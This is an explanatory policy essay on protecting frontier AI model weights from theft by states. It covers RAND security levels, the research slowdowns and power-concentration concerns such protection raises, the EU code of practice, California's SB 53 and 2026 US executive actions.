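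An ordinary employer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors, and at SL5 nobody may be alone with the machines that hold the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting research insights at the same levels could also mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

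SL5 requires buildings to be shielded against side channels. It also requires a model to take the same time over every calculation, so that attackers can't learn anything from the timing. This presumably means slowing down the faster calculations.

RAND says some of this work may take years, and Arnold says the same of secure data centres and protected supply chains. Neither gives a schedule for a particular company. If a secure site takes three years to build and a model that needs it arrives in one, the company will be two years late however much it spends, so it should plan for the models it expects to have when the site opens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might one day need the top levels to plan their buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks now, even if they finish them years later. Planning costs far less than building, and a company can stop if the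 threat turns out smaller than it feared.

These defences would also slow research. Rosen, the former White House official, says that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and limiting staff access could delay new models, Gupta reports. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the delay. A researcher who needs permission to move data may wait a day for an experiment that now takes an hour, but good tools inside the isolated network could shorten the wait.

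### Should state-proof security come before better models?

Arnold argues that security is urgent because secure facilities take years to build, while models improve within months. A company that waits until a model is dangerous will have nowhere safe to keep it. He would leave low-risk models mostly alone but require government-audited data centres, security clearances and official secrecy for the riskiest. A stricter view is that companies shouldn't train much more capable models until their security can withstand an attack by a state. There is a good argument for this, since a model can be stolen as soon as training has produced useful weights, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

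Opponents can reply that no company can currently meet that condition. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 wasn't achievable, so requiring it would stop training at every company that obeyed while others carried on. Requiring SL4 would be more realistic. A state's top-priority operations might still succeed, but each theft would take far more effort, and states have a limited number of skilled people.

A second objection is that no single company can afford security that would stop a state. Money is probably the smaller problem for the largest developers, because they can't buy secret intelligence or the power to run government background checks. Arnold answers that the government should treat the cost as a joint investment and share it. That would help the companies the government chose, but also give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

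Others worry that security would slow the leading company and let a rival overtake it. A theft would also shrink its lead, so the two losses can be compared. Suppose that a company is six months ahead and that a state has a 30 percent chance each year of stealing its best model and wiping out the lead. If better security cut that chance to 5 percent, it would save 1.5 months of lead a year on average. Slowing research by 12.5 percent would lose the same amount, because the company would complete only 10.5 months' worth of work in a year. On these invented figures, security protects the lead if it slows research by less than 12.5 percent. The calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, so a public-spirited company should accept a larger slowdown.

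Security strong enough to stop states might also concentrate power. If only a few people with security clearances can work on the strongest models, fewer people can notice and report abuse, and whoever grants the clearances can decide who gets the jobs. The best reply is that a company can stop people from copying a model without stopping them from examining it. Outside evaluators could test the model through a hardened interface, and staff without access to the file could still see what the company was using it for. This works less well for research insights, which can only be protected by letting fewer people know them. The objection is therefore strongest against Arnold's proposal to classify the methods for building models as well as the models.

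The last objection is that open-weight models will soon catch up, so it is wasteful to spend years protecting something that loses its value in four to eight months. However, a secure site would protect a succession of models, and it would nearly always hold a new one that outsiders couldn't match. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if the model was exceptionally good at hacking or sped up AI research. If open models also matched the best closed ones in those abilities, the objection would be right, and the 100 units of harm in the budget example would shrink towards 1.

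Much of the dispute depends on that harm estimate. The sensible compromise is to start the slow preparations now and require protection against states only for models with unusually dangerous abilities. A company could then keep training ordinary models, but it would have to promise to stop if a dangerous one was ready before that protection was in place, and companies have found such promises hard to keep.

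### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them adequately against theft. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

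Companies that sign the code must define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The code doesn't list states. A company that expects a state to attack would seem to have to include it, but the company itself decides whether to expect that. The duty to cover insiders is clearer, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to exclude anyone who can get access to systems that process the weights.

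The code also turns most of RAND's early measures into commitments. Signatories must keep a register of every place that holds their weights, limit how many people have unhardened access, restrict how fast data can leave, run background checks, test employees' integrity and use confidential computing "as appropriate". The code doesn't list independent layers of defence. A company doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, but the code doesn't specify how to treat a model that is worse overall but better at something dangerous.

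A company has to tell the EU's AI Office how its defences meet its goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's, but the public may learn little of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company has to publish only a high-level summary, and only when that is needed to reduce risks.

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That covers employees as well as hackers, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to ZwillGen,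 another law firm.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). If a spy quietly copied a frontier model, the developer would probably not have to report it on that ground, even though this is the kind of theft the public is least likely to hear about otherwise.

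### What the US government offers

The federal government has mostly offered help rather than imposed duties. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured light regulation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a voluntary government review before their release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the review's purpose as finding and repairing flaws in the systems, so a model could pass and still be easy to steal.

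Three days later Trump signed a memorandum that deals with theft more directly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly concerns the government's own use of AI, but it also gives several agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure their most advanced technology. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together, helping to vet staff, protecting data centres and doing security research that companies can't do alone. Companies can't buy most of this help. Threat intelligence would also help a company decide how to spend its security budget, because an intelligence agency may know what the company can only guess about which companies a foreign service is targeting and how.

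The memorandum doesn't give the agencies power to make a company accept help, or give companies a right to demand it. The 120 days ran out in early October. Two months later Rosen was still saying companies needed access to classified threat assessments, which suggests any sharing so far hasn't been enough.

In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to plan high-security computing facilities, but these are for the government's own work, so they won't necessarily protect the developers' copies of the weights. He also told agencies to start exchanging data and models across several secure networks. This could weaken security if the exchanges included frontier weights, because spies would have more copies to try to steal.

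A firmer approach would make companies meet a common standard. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to organise this:

- **A law with government inspections.** Congress would require high-risk developers to meet security standards, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would audit them, attempt break-ins and suspend operations at companies that failed. This offers the best protection against states and puts the heaviest burden on companies.
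- **A condition for selling to the government.** Only approved developers could supply federal agencies. This would cost the industry less, but a company could avoid the rules by giving up government customers.
- **Certification by the industry.** Companies would write the standards, which would make them practical but probably weaker.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Each company would choose its own defences, as American developers largely do now. Mitch and colleagues rate this lowest for security.

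The ratings are judgements drawn from interviews and from other industries, so they don't measure how much theft each option would prevent. The law with inspections deals best with the problem that companies bear only part of the harm from theft. Its main difficulty would be finding inspectors, because few people understand both AI data centres and intelligence services' methods, and the companies are trying to hire them too. Making security a condition of government sales would be easier, since agencies could write it into their contracts. But the condition would have to cover every copy of a model's weights, including those in commercial data centres, or a state could steal an uncovered copy.
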